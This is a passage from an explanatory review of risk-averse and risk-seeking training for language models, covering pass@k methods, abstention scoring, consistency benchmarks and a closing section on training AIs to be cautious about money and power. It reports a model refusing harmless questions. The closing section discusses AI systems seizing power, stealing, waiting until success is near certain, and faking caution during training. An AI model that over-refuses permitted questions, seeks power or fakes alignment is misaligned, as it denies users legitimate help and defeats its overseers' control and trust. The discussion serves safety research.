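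A model can have either kind of variance without the other. Suppose there are two criteria, and half of the model's answers meet only the first while the other half meet only the second. The average mark before standardizing is the same for every answer, but RVPO penalizes each answer because its standardized marks are uneven, at about 1 and −1. If half of the answers instead meet both criteria and the other half meet neither, the average mark varies as much as it can, but RVPO imposes no penalty because the marks within each answer are equal.

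Montero and colleagues tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with detailed marking criteria. They trained each model five times per method and evaluated each run at six points during training. The table shows the best and final scores, averaged across runs.

| Training signal | 7B, best | 7B, end | 14B, best | 14B, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall mark (GRPO) | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |
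| Average over criteria (GDPO) | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Lowest criterion only | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Soft minimum (RVPO) | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |

In the main result, RVPO scored 0.254 and GDPO scored 0.207. GDPO standardizes the marks in the same way but averages them, so the comparison isolates the effect of RVPO's soft minimum fairly well. It doesn't show that RVPO beats simpler training, because training on a single overall mark reached 0.242, and RVPO's standard deviation across runs was 0.017. RVPO's clearest gain over GDPO is at the end of training, when GDPO had lost most of its earlier progress and RVPO had kept much more. Even then, training on a single overall mark did about as well as RVPO at 7 billion parameters.

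RVPO shifted the balance between criteria as intended. In single runs at 7 billion parameters, its answers were more accurate and complete than GDPO's and took more account of context, but they communicated less well and followed instructions less closely. When the researchers trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and one for format, the models trained with RVPO learned the format sooner, but final accuracy was about the same for all methods.

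RVPO also needs a schedule for k. The medical runs in the table raised k from 0.5 to 2 during training, so they began close to the plain average and became more variance-averse, similar to Greenberg and colleagues' schedule. The result was sensitive to the schedule. In exploratory single runs, the one that raised k from 0.5 to 2 ended at 0.204, while the one that raised it from 1 to 2 ended at zero.

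### When the lowest score is a mistake

Any method that concentrates on low scores also concentrates on answers that the scorer wrongly marked down. Montero and colleagues tested this by flipping half the marks on one criterion at random, which made it meaningless. Training on only the lowest mark then gave that criterion 2.1 times its equal share of influence. RVPO's more moderate aversion limited this to 1.2 times, though neither method could detect that the criterion was unreliable. HealthBench scores barely changed, but the tests covered only a 3-billion-parameter model and random errors. Systematic errors that a policy can learn to exploit could do more harm.

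CVaR can amplify the influence of wrong human comparisons, and Ni and Lai propose a remedy. Their algorithm gives a comparison less weight when it involves features that earlier comparisons covered poorly, because a false label does the most damage there. It sets the weight before receiving the label, so an adversary can't increase a label's influence by flipping it. In simulated decision problems with four kinds of attack, the weights consistently reduced the total shortfall from the best policy, compared with the same method without them.

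## Can training that favours the best answers solve more problems?

Training that favours a language model's best answers can raise the number of problems it solves in a fixed number of attempts, and some methods do this without lowering accuracy on a single attempt. Users benefit only if they can tell which attempt is right. If a flawed reward model chooses among the attempts, most of the gain can disappear, especially on problems the language model rarely solves.

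### Do trained models solve fewer problems?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models had much higher pass@1, but the starting models had higher pass@k once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

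To estimate pass@k, researchers sample n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The result is the share of all groups of k that contain at least one correct answer. One correct answer among 16 gives a pass@4 of 25%.

The table follows one GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, with 2,000 competition problems for training and 821 others for testing.

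| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The two measures can move in opposite directions when a model improves on some problems and gets worse on others. Suppose it solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 61%.

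Lucky guesses explain little of the starting models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable GSM8K problems and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems the starting model had solved, and for 23 of the trained model's 25. Lower entropy explains only part of the gap, since the trained model still fell behind when its temperature was raised to match the starting model's entropy. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

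Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without teaching it new ones. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

Later results show that this is not a general limit on reinforcement learning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) started with a 4-billion-parameter model that solved none of a family of synthetic problems in 128 attempts. After several stages of reinforcement learning, the model solved all of them. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the starting model's only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems were just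 beyond what the model could reliably solve. Standard mathematics and programming tests do not meet the first condition, because pretraining covers those subjects heavily.

Even on mathematics, the starting model does not always catch up with the trained model within a practical number of attempts. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GRPO raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 19.2% to 42.6% and its pass@32 from 62.7% to 69.4%. The trained model's lead shrank from 23 points at one attempt to 7 at 32, so the starting model might still overtake it with more attempts.

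### How RS-GRPO favours rare successes

Jiang and colleagues try to prevent the loss at large k with a risk-seeking objective, the entropic value with a positive ρ. Their method, RS-GRPO, puts that objective's gradient weight in place of GRPO's advantage:

(1/ρ) × (exp(ρr) / average of exp(ρr) − 1),

where the average covers all the answers sampled for the prompt.

If one of 16 answers with pass/fail rewards is correct and ρ = 2, the average of exp(2r) is (7.39 + 15)/16, or 1.40, and the correct answer's weight is ½ × (7.39/1.40 − 1) = 2.14. Ordinary training, which subtracts the mean reward, would give it a weight of 0.94. If 15 answers are correct, the penalty on the wrong one is 0.43, compared with 0.94 in ordinary training.

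With pass/fail rewards, a positive ρ changes only how much each prompt counts. It multiplies all the weights in a group by 2.3 when one answer is correct and by 0.46 when 15 are. This makes the hard prompt's influence relative to the easy one about five times what it is in ordinary training.

With graded rewards, a positive ρ can also change which answer the policy converges on. Jiang and colleagues demonstrate this with a bandit problem, in which a policy repeatedly chooses among 100 options with fixed rewards. The best option earns 1.0, and a separate local peak earns 0.6. They started the policy sharply concentrated on the local peak, to imitate a pretrained model that strongly favours a mediocre solution. The policy stayed at 0.6 under ordinary training and with ρ below 4, but reached 1.0 with ρ of 4 or more.

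They also prove that an ordinary update can make the best option less likely. Suppose a policy picks an option worth 0.6 with probability 90%, one worth 0 with probability 9.9% and one worth 1 with probability 0.1%. The mean reward is 0.541, so the option worth 0.6 is slightly better than average. Because the policy picks it so often, its logit rises much faster than the best option's. A small step at a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the best option's probability by about 0.4% of its value.

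A large enough ρ always reverses this, but too large a ρ slows learning. In the same example, the best option's probability rises by about 0.7% at ρ = 20 but only 0.2% at ρ = 100. Once exp(ρr) is negligible for every other option, the best option's weight is close to (1/ρ) × (1/0.001 − 1), which shrinks as ρ grows. Jiang and colleagues prove that this slowdown occurs for any policy and set of rewards once ρ is large enough.

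The extra weight on hard prompts is a more likely explanation than the bandit result for gains on mathematics problems with pass/fail rewards. The bandit result does not apply to these problems, because an ordinary update can favour a mediocre option over the best one only if some option scores between the best and the worst, and pass/fail rewards have no middle score.

### What RS-GRPO gained and lost

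Jiang and colleagues trained five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives averages over the six sets for three of the models.

| Model | Training problems | GRPO, pass@1 | RS-GRPO, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@32 | RS-GRPO, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepMath | 21.4% | 21.3% | 37.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepMath | 26.6% | 28.6% | 45.3% | 48.3% |
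| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO | 24.5% | 26.4% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH | 27.7% | 30.3% | 48.1% | 53.1% |

The results consistently favour RS-GRPO on pass@32, though the table doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs. Five of the six test sets contain only 30 or 40 problems, so solving one more problem in any of those sets raises its pass@32 by about three points.

For these three models, GRPO fell below the starting model beyond 256 attempts, while RS-GRPO stayed above it. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, even RS-GRPO fell below the starting model when the number of attempts was high. Llama's pass@32 on MATH-500 was 89.6% before training, 78.4% after GRPO and 83.8% after RS-GRPO.

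RS-GRPO made the model less reliable on some easy problems. Jiang and colleagues compared the two trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the five small test sets, with 1,024 answers per problem. About 8% of problems went from never solved under GRPO to solved up to 40% of the time under RS-GRPO, and 3% moved the other way. Another 3%, only about five problems, went from always solved to solved 60–100% of the time, and 1% moved the other way. A weaker penalty on the last few mistakes would produce this pattern.

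With larger values of ρ, the model solved more of the training problems at least once, but its average reward rose more slowly. A moderate value, ρ = 2, gave the best balance. Jiang and colleagues also tried lowering ρ during training, switching to the mean partway through, and using a larger ρ for harder prompts. None of these gave a higher pass@1 than a constant ρ of 2.

### Training on pass@k directly

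A trainer can also make pass@k the objective. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) does this with a method called PKPO, which considers every group of k answers from the n sampled for a prompt. A correct answer earns credit only in groups where all the other answers are wrong, because those groups would fail without it. When rewards are graded, an answer earns credit equal to the amount it raises the group's best score.

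Mahdavi and colleagues instead multiply the ordinary weights by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the share of correct answers. Chen, Qin and colleagues treat a group of k answers as one attempt that succeeds if any of them is right. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) shows that the average reward of these groups is the pass@k estimate above, and each answer's weight comes from comparing the groups that contain it with this average. The table compares the weights for 16 answers, with k = 4 for the pass@k methods.

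| Method | Right answer, 1 of 16 correct | Wrong answer, 1 of 16 correct | Right answer, 15 of 16 correct | Wrong answer, 15 of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | +0.94 | −0.06 | +0.06 | −0.94 |
| RS-GRPO, ρ = 2 | +2.14 | −0.14 | +0.03 | −0.43 |
| PKPO | +1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | +3.09 | −0.21 | almost 0 | −0.001 |
| Chen, Qin and colleagues | +1.73 | −0.12 | 0 | 0 |

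Jiang and colleagues compared their method, RS-GRPO, with two pass@k methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the DeepMath problems, and chose k = 4 for those methods. Mahdavi and colleagues' method reached 51.0% on pass@32 and Chen, Qin and colleagues' method 49.8%, both above RS-GRPO's 48.3%. But their pass@1 was 26.2% and 26.3%, about two points below RS-GRPO and slightly below GRPO. Training with the pass@k methods almost stops on a prompt once the model usually solves it, because four attempts are then nearly certain to include a success. RS-GRPO keeps correcting the remaining mistakes, which may explain its better pass@1.

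In tests by Jiang and colleagues, PKPO did worse than GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a lower pass@1 (16.7%) and a lower pass@32 (36.6%). They attribute this to PKPO's lack of negative weights, which made entropy collapse quickly. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes a version of the objective whose weights average zero, to make training more stable.

Walder and Karkhanis report much better results for PKPO in their own experiments. The table compares training for pass@1 with training for pass@8. They used an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles.

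| Task | Model | Trained for pass@1: pass@1 | Trained for pass@1: pass@16 | Trained for pass@8: pass@1 | Trained for pass@8: pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Gemma2-9B | 22.2% | 42.6% | 20.7% | 48.4% |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 51.2% | 56.8% | 48.6% | 61.9% |
| Programming | Gemma2-9B | 37.7% | 61.0% | 35.8% | 71.9% |
| Programming | Llama-3.1-8B | 67.4% | 72.8% | 63.6% | 79.3% |
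| ARC-AGI-1 | Gemma2-9B | 2.0% | 8.2% | 26.7% | 44.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 8.0% | 29.7% | 43.1% |

In mathematics and programming, training for pass@8 raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points and lowered pass@1 by 2 to 4. On the puzzles it greatly improved both, because ordinary training had stalled. Gemma2-9B solved 12% of the training puzzles at least once under ordinary training, compared with 84% under PKPO. A risk-seeking objective can therefore raise pass@1 when a model can only start learning from rare successes.

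Walder and Karkhanis also avoided the loss of pass@1 by training for pass@8 during the first 1,500 steps and for pass@1 after that. The final model had a higher pass@k for every k above 1. Jiang and colleagues got no benefit from a similar schedule, so the effect of switching may depend on the method or the task.

### Why accuracy on single attempts can fall

For any one prompt, raising pass@1 also raises pass@k. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two can still conflict across many prompts. All prompts share model parameters, so an update that helps the model solve one problem can make it worse at another. Pass@k training multiplies each prompt's gradient by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the prompt's pass@1, which gives hard prompts far more influence.

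Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each easy prompt, which make up 90% of the set, and a 5% chance of solving each hard prompt, which make up the rest. An update raises accuracy by one percentage point on the hard prompts and lowers it by half a point on the easy ones. Average pass@1 falls by 0.35 points. Pass@4 weights changes in accuracy by 3.43 on a hard prompt and 0.032 on an easy one, so it rises by about 0.33 points. Barakat and colleagues prove that a single pass@k update can raise pass@k while lowering pass@1 when improving the prompts it favours conflicts with improving average accuracy and the step is small enough.

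The conflict is not inevitable. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, maximize the average of log p instead of the average of p. Since

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …],

and (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail, the gradient is a sum of the gradients of pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their method, MaxRL, thus trains for many numbers of attempts at once. In practice, it divides each reward's distance from the group mean by that mean. One correct answer among 16 gets a weight of 15, and one wrong answer among 16 gets −1, so MaxRL favours hard prompts without neglecting easy ones.

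With pass/fail rewards, RS-GRPO's entropic value is (1/ρ) log(1 + p(exp(ρ) − 1)), which is close to 1 + (1/ρ) log p when ρ is large. MaxRL therefore resembles RS-GRPO at a very large ρ, but without the factor 1/ρ that makes learning slow.

Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested each on four sets. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on pass@1, and in seven of the eight comparisons its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the starting model's. With a perfect checker, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts as MaxRL to reach the same success rate. They also trained a 360-million-parameter model on school mathematics problems for up to 50 passes. MaxRL improved more slowly than the other methods at first but overtook them after about 30 passes.

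These results come from small models. MaxRL's largest language model had 4 billion parameters, and the largest model in the other comparisons of risk-seeking training had 9 billion. Leading models already solve almost every problem in some test sets, so testing whether this training would help them requires harder problems.

Pass@k can also rise without the model finding more ways to solve each problem, because it depends only on p and is the same whether the correct answers are all identical or all different. MaxRL was one of the three methods that nearly always reduced the variety of correct solutions in the ModeBench tests by d'Aliberti and colleagues.

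Variety helps when requirements change after the model has answered. D'Aliberti and colleagues took eight answers to each problem, removed an option such as a colour or an ingredient, and checked which answers were still valid. Models trained on a stored example of every solution they had found were more likely to have a valid answer left.

### Who picks the right answer?

A user who draws 256 answers still has to find a correct one among them. Tests can identify a working program, and a proof checker such as Lean can identify a valid formal proof. Majority voting can't replace these checks on hard problems, because when a correct answer appears only once in 100 attempts, some wrong answer will usually appear more often.

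With graded rewards, favouring the best answers can lower the average. A strategy that scores 10 half the time and 1 otherwise has a mean of 5.5, below the steady strategy's 6. Its entropic value at ρ = 2 is about 9.65, so RS-GRPO would favour it. This suits a user who can draw ten answers and recognize the best, since at least one scores 10 in 99.9% of cases, but a user who reads only the first answer would do better on average with the steady strategy.

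A checker that makes mistakes limits the gain from repeated attempts. Suppose it accepts every right answer and a fraction f of wrong ones, and the user takes an accepted answer at random. If the model is right with probability p, an accepted answer is right with probability

p / (p + f(1 − p)).

More attempts make the checker more likely to accept an answer, but they don't raise this limit. The table gives the chance that the user gets a right answer when f is 10%.

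| Accuracy of one attempt | 16 attempts, perfect checker | 16 attempts, flawed checker | 256 attempts, perfect checker | 256 attempts, flawed checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 51% | almost 100% | 53% |
| 1% | 15% | 8% | 92% | 9% |

On the harder problem, raising the number of attempts from 16 to 256 adds 77 points with a perfect checker but only one or two with the flawed one. For more than half of the accepted answers to be right, the checker has to accept wrong answers at a lower rate than the model produces right ones. Checking therefore has to be strictest for rare successes, which are the ones risk-seeking training favours.

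A learned reward model can do worse than this because it may give its highest score to an answer it overrates. Accuracy can then fall as the number of attempts grows, as it did in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

Training with a positive ρ reinforces overrated answers more strongly. Suppose a reward model correctly gives 15 answers a score of 6 but gives another equally good answer a 9. Under the mean reward, the overrated answer gets a weight of 2.8 and each of the others gets −0.19. At ρ = 2 the weights are 7.2 and −0.48, so training moves the model towards the overrated answer faster. Pessimism about uncertain rewards would have the opposite effect.

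Pass/fail checkers are also vulnerable, especially on problems that the model cannot solve. If a checker wrongly accepts one of 16 failed attempts, that attempt looks like a rare success and gets a weight of 0.94 under the mean reward, 2.14 under RS-GRPO and 15 under MaxRL. Stricter checking reduces the risk, though it may reject some correct answers. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* favours strictness when training a model to check answers, with a penalty of 0.8 for accepting a wrong answer and 0.3 for rejecting a right one.

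## When is a lower average worth paying for predictability?

A lower average score is worth accepting when a bad answer does more harm than its score reflects, and the user can neither discard it nor undo the damage. If the reward already counts the full harm, training on the average is enough, and extra caution makes answers worse.

### How much harm changes the choice

The gamble averages 7.3 and the steady strategy 6, so a trainer who trusts the scores picks the gamble. But a clumsy poem and a dangerous drug dose could both score 1. Suppose a bad answer's true value is −H and the other scores are accurate. The gamble then averages 7 − 0.3H, which is below 6 when H exceeds about 3.3.

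More generally, if the gamble fails with probability q, the steady strategy is better when

q × loss > (1 − q) × gain,

where the loss is how much worse a failure is than the steady answer, and the gain is how much better a success is. At q = 0.3, the loss has to be more than 7/3 times the gain. In the raw scores it is only 5/4 times the gain. Risk aversion makes sense when harm grows fast enough at the bottom of the scale to close that difference.

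Rarer failures have to be much worse to change the choice. If the gamble failed only 1% of the time, a bad answer would have to be worth less than −390. Recommending a dangerous dose might well be that bad, but writing a clumsy poem would not be.

A developer who knows H can write it into the reward. Training on the mean then leads to the right choice without a risk-sensitive objective. Such objectives are useful when the reward doesn't distinguish a dangerous answer from a merely poor one. Rewards fitted to human comparisons often have this flaw, because comparisons don't record how much worse one answer is than the other. Putting extra weight on low scores partly makes up for the missing information, but it also penalizes harmless failures.

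### Four conditions that shift the balance

First, predictability matters less when the user can choose among several answers. A user who draws two answers from the gamble and recognizes the better one gets a 10 in 91% of cases, while the steady strategy still gives a 6. The gamble is then better unless H exceeds 34, ten times the earlier limit.

The second is whether many small results add up for the same person. Someone who asks 1,000 minor questions and cares only about the total can expect about 7,300 points from the gamble, give or take 130, and 6,000 from the steady strategy, so the gamble is practically certain to win. The steady strategy would still have the higher entropic value at ρ = −0.2, because with a fixed ρ, independent gambles that each have a lower value than the steady option also have a lower value as a series. A developer who trained with this measure would give up an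 almost certain gain.

This argument doesn't apply to 1,000 patients who ask one question each. About 300 of them get a bad answer, and the good answers to the other 700 don't help them.

Failures that many users share are worse still. Suppose a company can repair the damage for at most 40% of its users at once. If answers fail independently, about 30% of users need help and all of them get it. If one flaw makes everyone's answers fail together 30% of the time, 60% of users go without help each time, or 18% on average. The average score is the same in both cases. A penalty on variance across repeated answers would not detect such a flaw either, because all the flawed answers would score alike.

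The third condition is whether a mistake can be undone. If the user notices a bad answer and then asks for the steady one, the gamble is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (6 − c) = 8.8 − 0.3c,

where c is the cost of the failed attempt. It beats the steady strategy unless c exceeds 9.3 points.

Finally, the choice depends on how far the developer can trust the reward. If the gamble's scores of 10 are really worth less than 8.1 on average, the steady strategy has the higher true mean, and even a risk-neutral trainer should prefer it. A developer who doubts high scores has reason to discount them, but not to use CVaR, which ignores high scores and amplifies errors in low ones.

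### Medicine, ideas, code and agents

Liu and colleagues suggest a small α for medical advice, legal help and disaster management, and a larger one for casual conversation and creative writing. The four conditions support this division, with some qualifications.

A patient usually reads one answer, can't easily tell whether it is right, and may act on it irreversibly. It is therefore reasonable to accept a lower average score in exchange for fewer dangerous answers. But a predictable answer isn't necessarily a safe one. If a model told everyone with chest pain to rest and see a doctor next week, its answers would be consistent, but some of those people would die. Risk-averse training helps only if the reward also penalizes needless delay and refusal.

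In brainstorming, a reader can discard a bad idea in seconds, and one very good idea can justify the whole list. A developer therefore has little reason to accept a lower average in exchange for predictability, and good reason to favour variety.

Variable quality does little harm while a model is drafting code that has good tests, since the tests reject most failures before anyone uses them. Predictability matters more at release, because tests miss some flaws and a flaw in a widely used library reaches all its users at once. A sensible developer would let the model take risks in its drafts and then apply strict checks before release.

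Errors accumulate in agent tasks that require many actions in a row. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time and one failure ruins the task, the task succeeds only 37% of the time. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the task succeeds 90% of the time. With steps that succeed 99% of the time, noticing each failure and retrying once raises the task's success rate to 99%, if the attempts are independent. But a retry can't recover deleted data or a payment to the wrong account, so the right level of caution varies from one action to the next. An adjustable policy like the one Liu and colleagues trained could in principle adjust its caution this way, though they tested it only on single answers.

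### Guessing or saying "I don't know"

Factual questions make the price of caution easy to calculate, because a model can decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose instructing the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model is right with probability p, answering earns on average

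p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 therefore correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 preprint misprints the second penalty as 2.)

Ordinary accuracy scoring corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0, where even a wild guess is better than declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

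The rule is risk-neutral because it includes the harm of a wrong answer in the score and then maximizes the average. Adding risk aversion would count that harm twice. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. A model that is 80% sure earns 0.2 points on average by answering, so it should answer. The variance of its score is 2.56, so subtracting λ times the variance would make it decline if λ were above 0.078.

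In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) measured how many right answers models lose by declining to answer. They gave four models from 2025 the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test. In the cautious version, each model answered each question twice and declined if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the scores they report with penalties of 0 and 1. The last column gives the penalty at which the wrong answers avoided offset the right answers lost.

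| Model | Right, normal | Wrong, normal | Right, cautious | Wrong, cautious | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% | 0.30 |

Caution lowered accuracy in every case, but it was still worth having for all four models if a wrong answer does at least 0.53 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

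Stating the penalty in the prompt made the models decline more often, but not often enough. Without the second answer as a check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Most users never state a penalty, so the model's default matters. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated that Gemma 27B, an open model, was as likely to decline as to answer when its confidence was about 39%. This low default threshold would be right if a wrong answer lost only 0.63 points. For products that answer questions from a company's documents, *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) sets the penalty at 4 points, which makes answering worthwhile only at 80% confidence or more. The products receive no information about the penalty, so the test measures the caution that customers get.

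### Measuring the worst answers

Average scores don't show how bad a model's worst answers are. HealthBench, the medical test that Montero and colleagues used, can also report a worst-of-k score. The tester samples k answers to each question, keeps the lowest mark and averages these marks over all the questions. For the gamble, the result is

1 + 9 × 0.7^k,

which is 7.3 for one answer, 5.4 for the worst of two and 1.03 for the worst of 16. The steady strategy scores 6 throughout, so it already wins at k = 2. Like α in CVaR, k sets the level of caution, and a large k judges the model almost entirely by its worst case.

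For answers that are either right or wrong, the corresponding measure is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, whereas pass@k requires only one success. Model A, which gets every question right half the time, has a pass^4 of 6%. Model B, which always gets the same half of the questions right, has a pass^4 of 50%. Training that turned Model A into Model B would greatly raise pass^4, even though it would remove most of the benefit of trying again.

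*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. A model answers each variant four times and passes the group only if all 16 answers are correct. The five best models got 96% to 98% of individual answers right but passed only 86% of groups on average.

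If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would pass only 61% of groups. The actual figure is higher because failures are concentrated on certain questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable model, got 97.8% of questions right with one attempt and 97.9% with the best of four. On most of the questions it fails, it fails every time, so reducing the variance of its answers would achieve very little. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong. The other half came from questions that it got right only some of the time, and training for consistency directly addresses only that half.

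Caution can also make a model less reliable. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer harmless questions in 1.6% of attempts, which lowered the share of groups it passed from 67.4% to 63.0%. By contrast, giving models more time to reason often improved consistency without lowering the average. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 63.1% of groups at low effort and 80.5% at high effort, though high effort required more computation.

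These results overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even though the final set included only those that at least three of four volunteers had solved.

### Caution about money and power

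Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, as a safeguard against systems with harmful goals. For example, developers would train a system to prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

Training a model to be cautious about money is different from risk-averse training, which concerns the reward used to update the model. CVaR training could make a model's film reviews more predictable without affecting its choices about money. A developer could also teach caution about money by maximizing an ordinary average reward, with 1 point for choosing the safer of two lotteries and 0 for choosing the other.

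The safeguard is meant for a system that would seize power if it could. Suppose such a system has a 50% chance of succeeding. If it is risk-neutral about resources, people would have to offer it more than half of everything to make cooperation more attractive. Forethought instead recommends training systems towards the utility function

u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w),

where w is wealth in dollars. This ranks gambles in the same way as the entropic value with ρ = −0.01 per dollar. Even unlimited wealth has a utility of at most 1, so an attempt to seize power is worth at most 0.5. If the system thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it, an offer of $394 is enough to make cooperation the better choice.

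Too much caution could backfire. A much more risk-averse system would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394.

Forethought argues that such systems could remain useful, because they can be cautious with their own wealth without being cautious with other people's. Hedge funds design bonuses so that traders who are careful with their own money still take worthwhile risks with the fund's. If a similar approach works for AI, users would not have to accept a lower average to get the safeguard.

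Some models already become more cautious as the stakes rise. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 valued gambles at about 5% below their expected value at stakes of $10, and about 15% below at $10 million. GPT 5.6 Sol went from neutral to about 8% below over the same range. Two open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to neutral throughout. A test with small sums can therefore misrepresent how a model will handle large ones.

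### Does the caution carry over to the highest stakes?

Developers can't safely give a system a real chance to seize power during training, so they have to hope that caution learned on small gambles extends to enormous ones. The 2026 workshop paper *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tested whether it does by training Qwen3-8B on low-stakes choices, then asking it to choose between a safe option labelled "Cooperate" and a risky one with an astronomically large prize.

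Before training, the model cooperated 2.45% of the time. This rose to 65% after supervised fine-tuning and 46% after DPO, and the best method reached 67%. The full paper's figures are three to six percentage points higher. Smaller and larger Qwen models and two other model families showed similar effects. Scores on a general knowledge test did not fall significantly.

The caution clearly carried over, but not reliably enough to serve as a safeguard. A model that cooperates 67% of the time would get through ten independent choices without rebelling only about 2% of the time. The choices were also hypothetical, and the models were small.

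The paper also found that the caution partly spread to gambles with a user's money, where, under Forethought's proposal, the model should follow the user's own attitude to risk. The paper presents this as evidence that the training generalizes, but a user who wants the highest expected profit would earn less on average. Designing the system's payments differently might prevent this, but the experiment didn't test that.

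Critics raised further objections in the online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*:

- A cautious system might simply wait until it is almost certain to succeed. The proposal's supporters accept this, but argue that people could first pay the system to reveal its goals and do safety research.
- A failed attempt to seize power would be much more convincing evidence of danger than a system that quietly accepts a deal. Supporters reply that risk-neutral systems would make such attempts only if they had some real chance of success, which is a risk in itself.
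- Payment can only buy work that people are able to judge, and safety research is hard to judge. Supporters suggest bonuses that people pay later, once they can tell whether the work was good.
- A system with harmful goals might pretend to be cautious during training. Supporters think this is less likely than for other safety training, because caution about money is simple and quick to learn.

The last objection is the most serious, since the others matter only if training produces real caution. The Qwen3-8B experiment can't answer it, because nothing suggests that the model had hidden goals to protect. Forethought also acknowledges that a very risk-averse system that cared only about human welfare might disobey an instruction that would almost certainly do great good, because of a tiny chance of catastrophe.

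In the same discussion, a critic and a defender of the proposal largely agreed that developers should still aim first for systems with good goals, and treat caution about resources as a fallback in case they fail.
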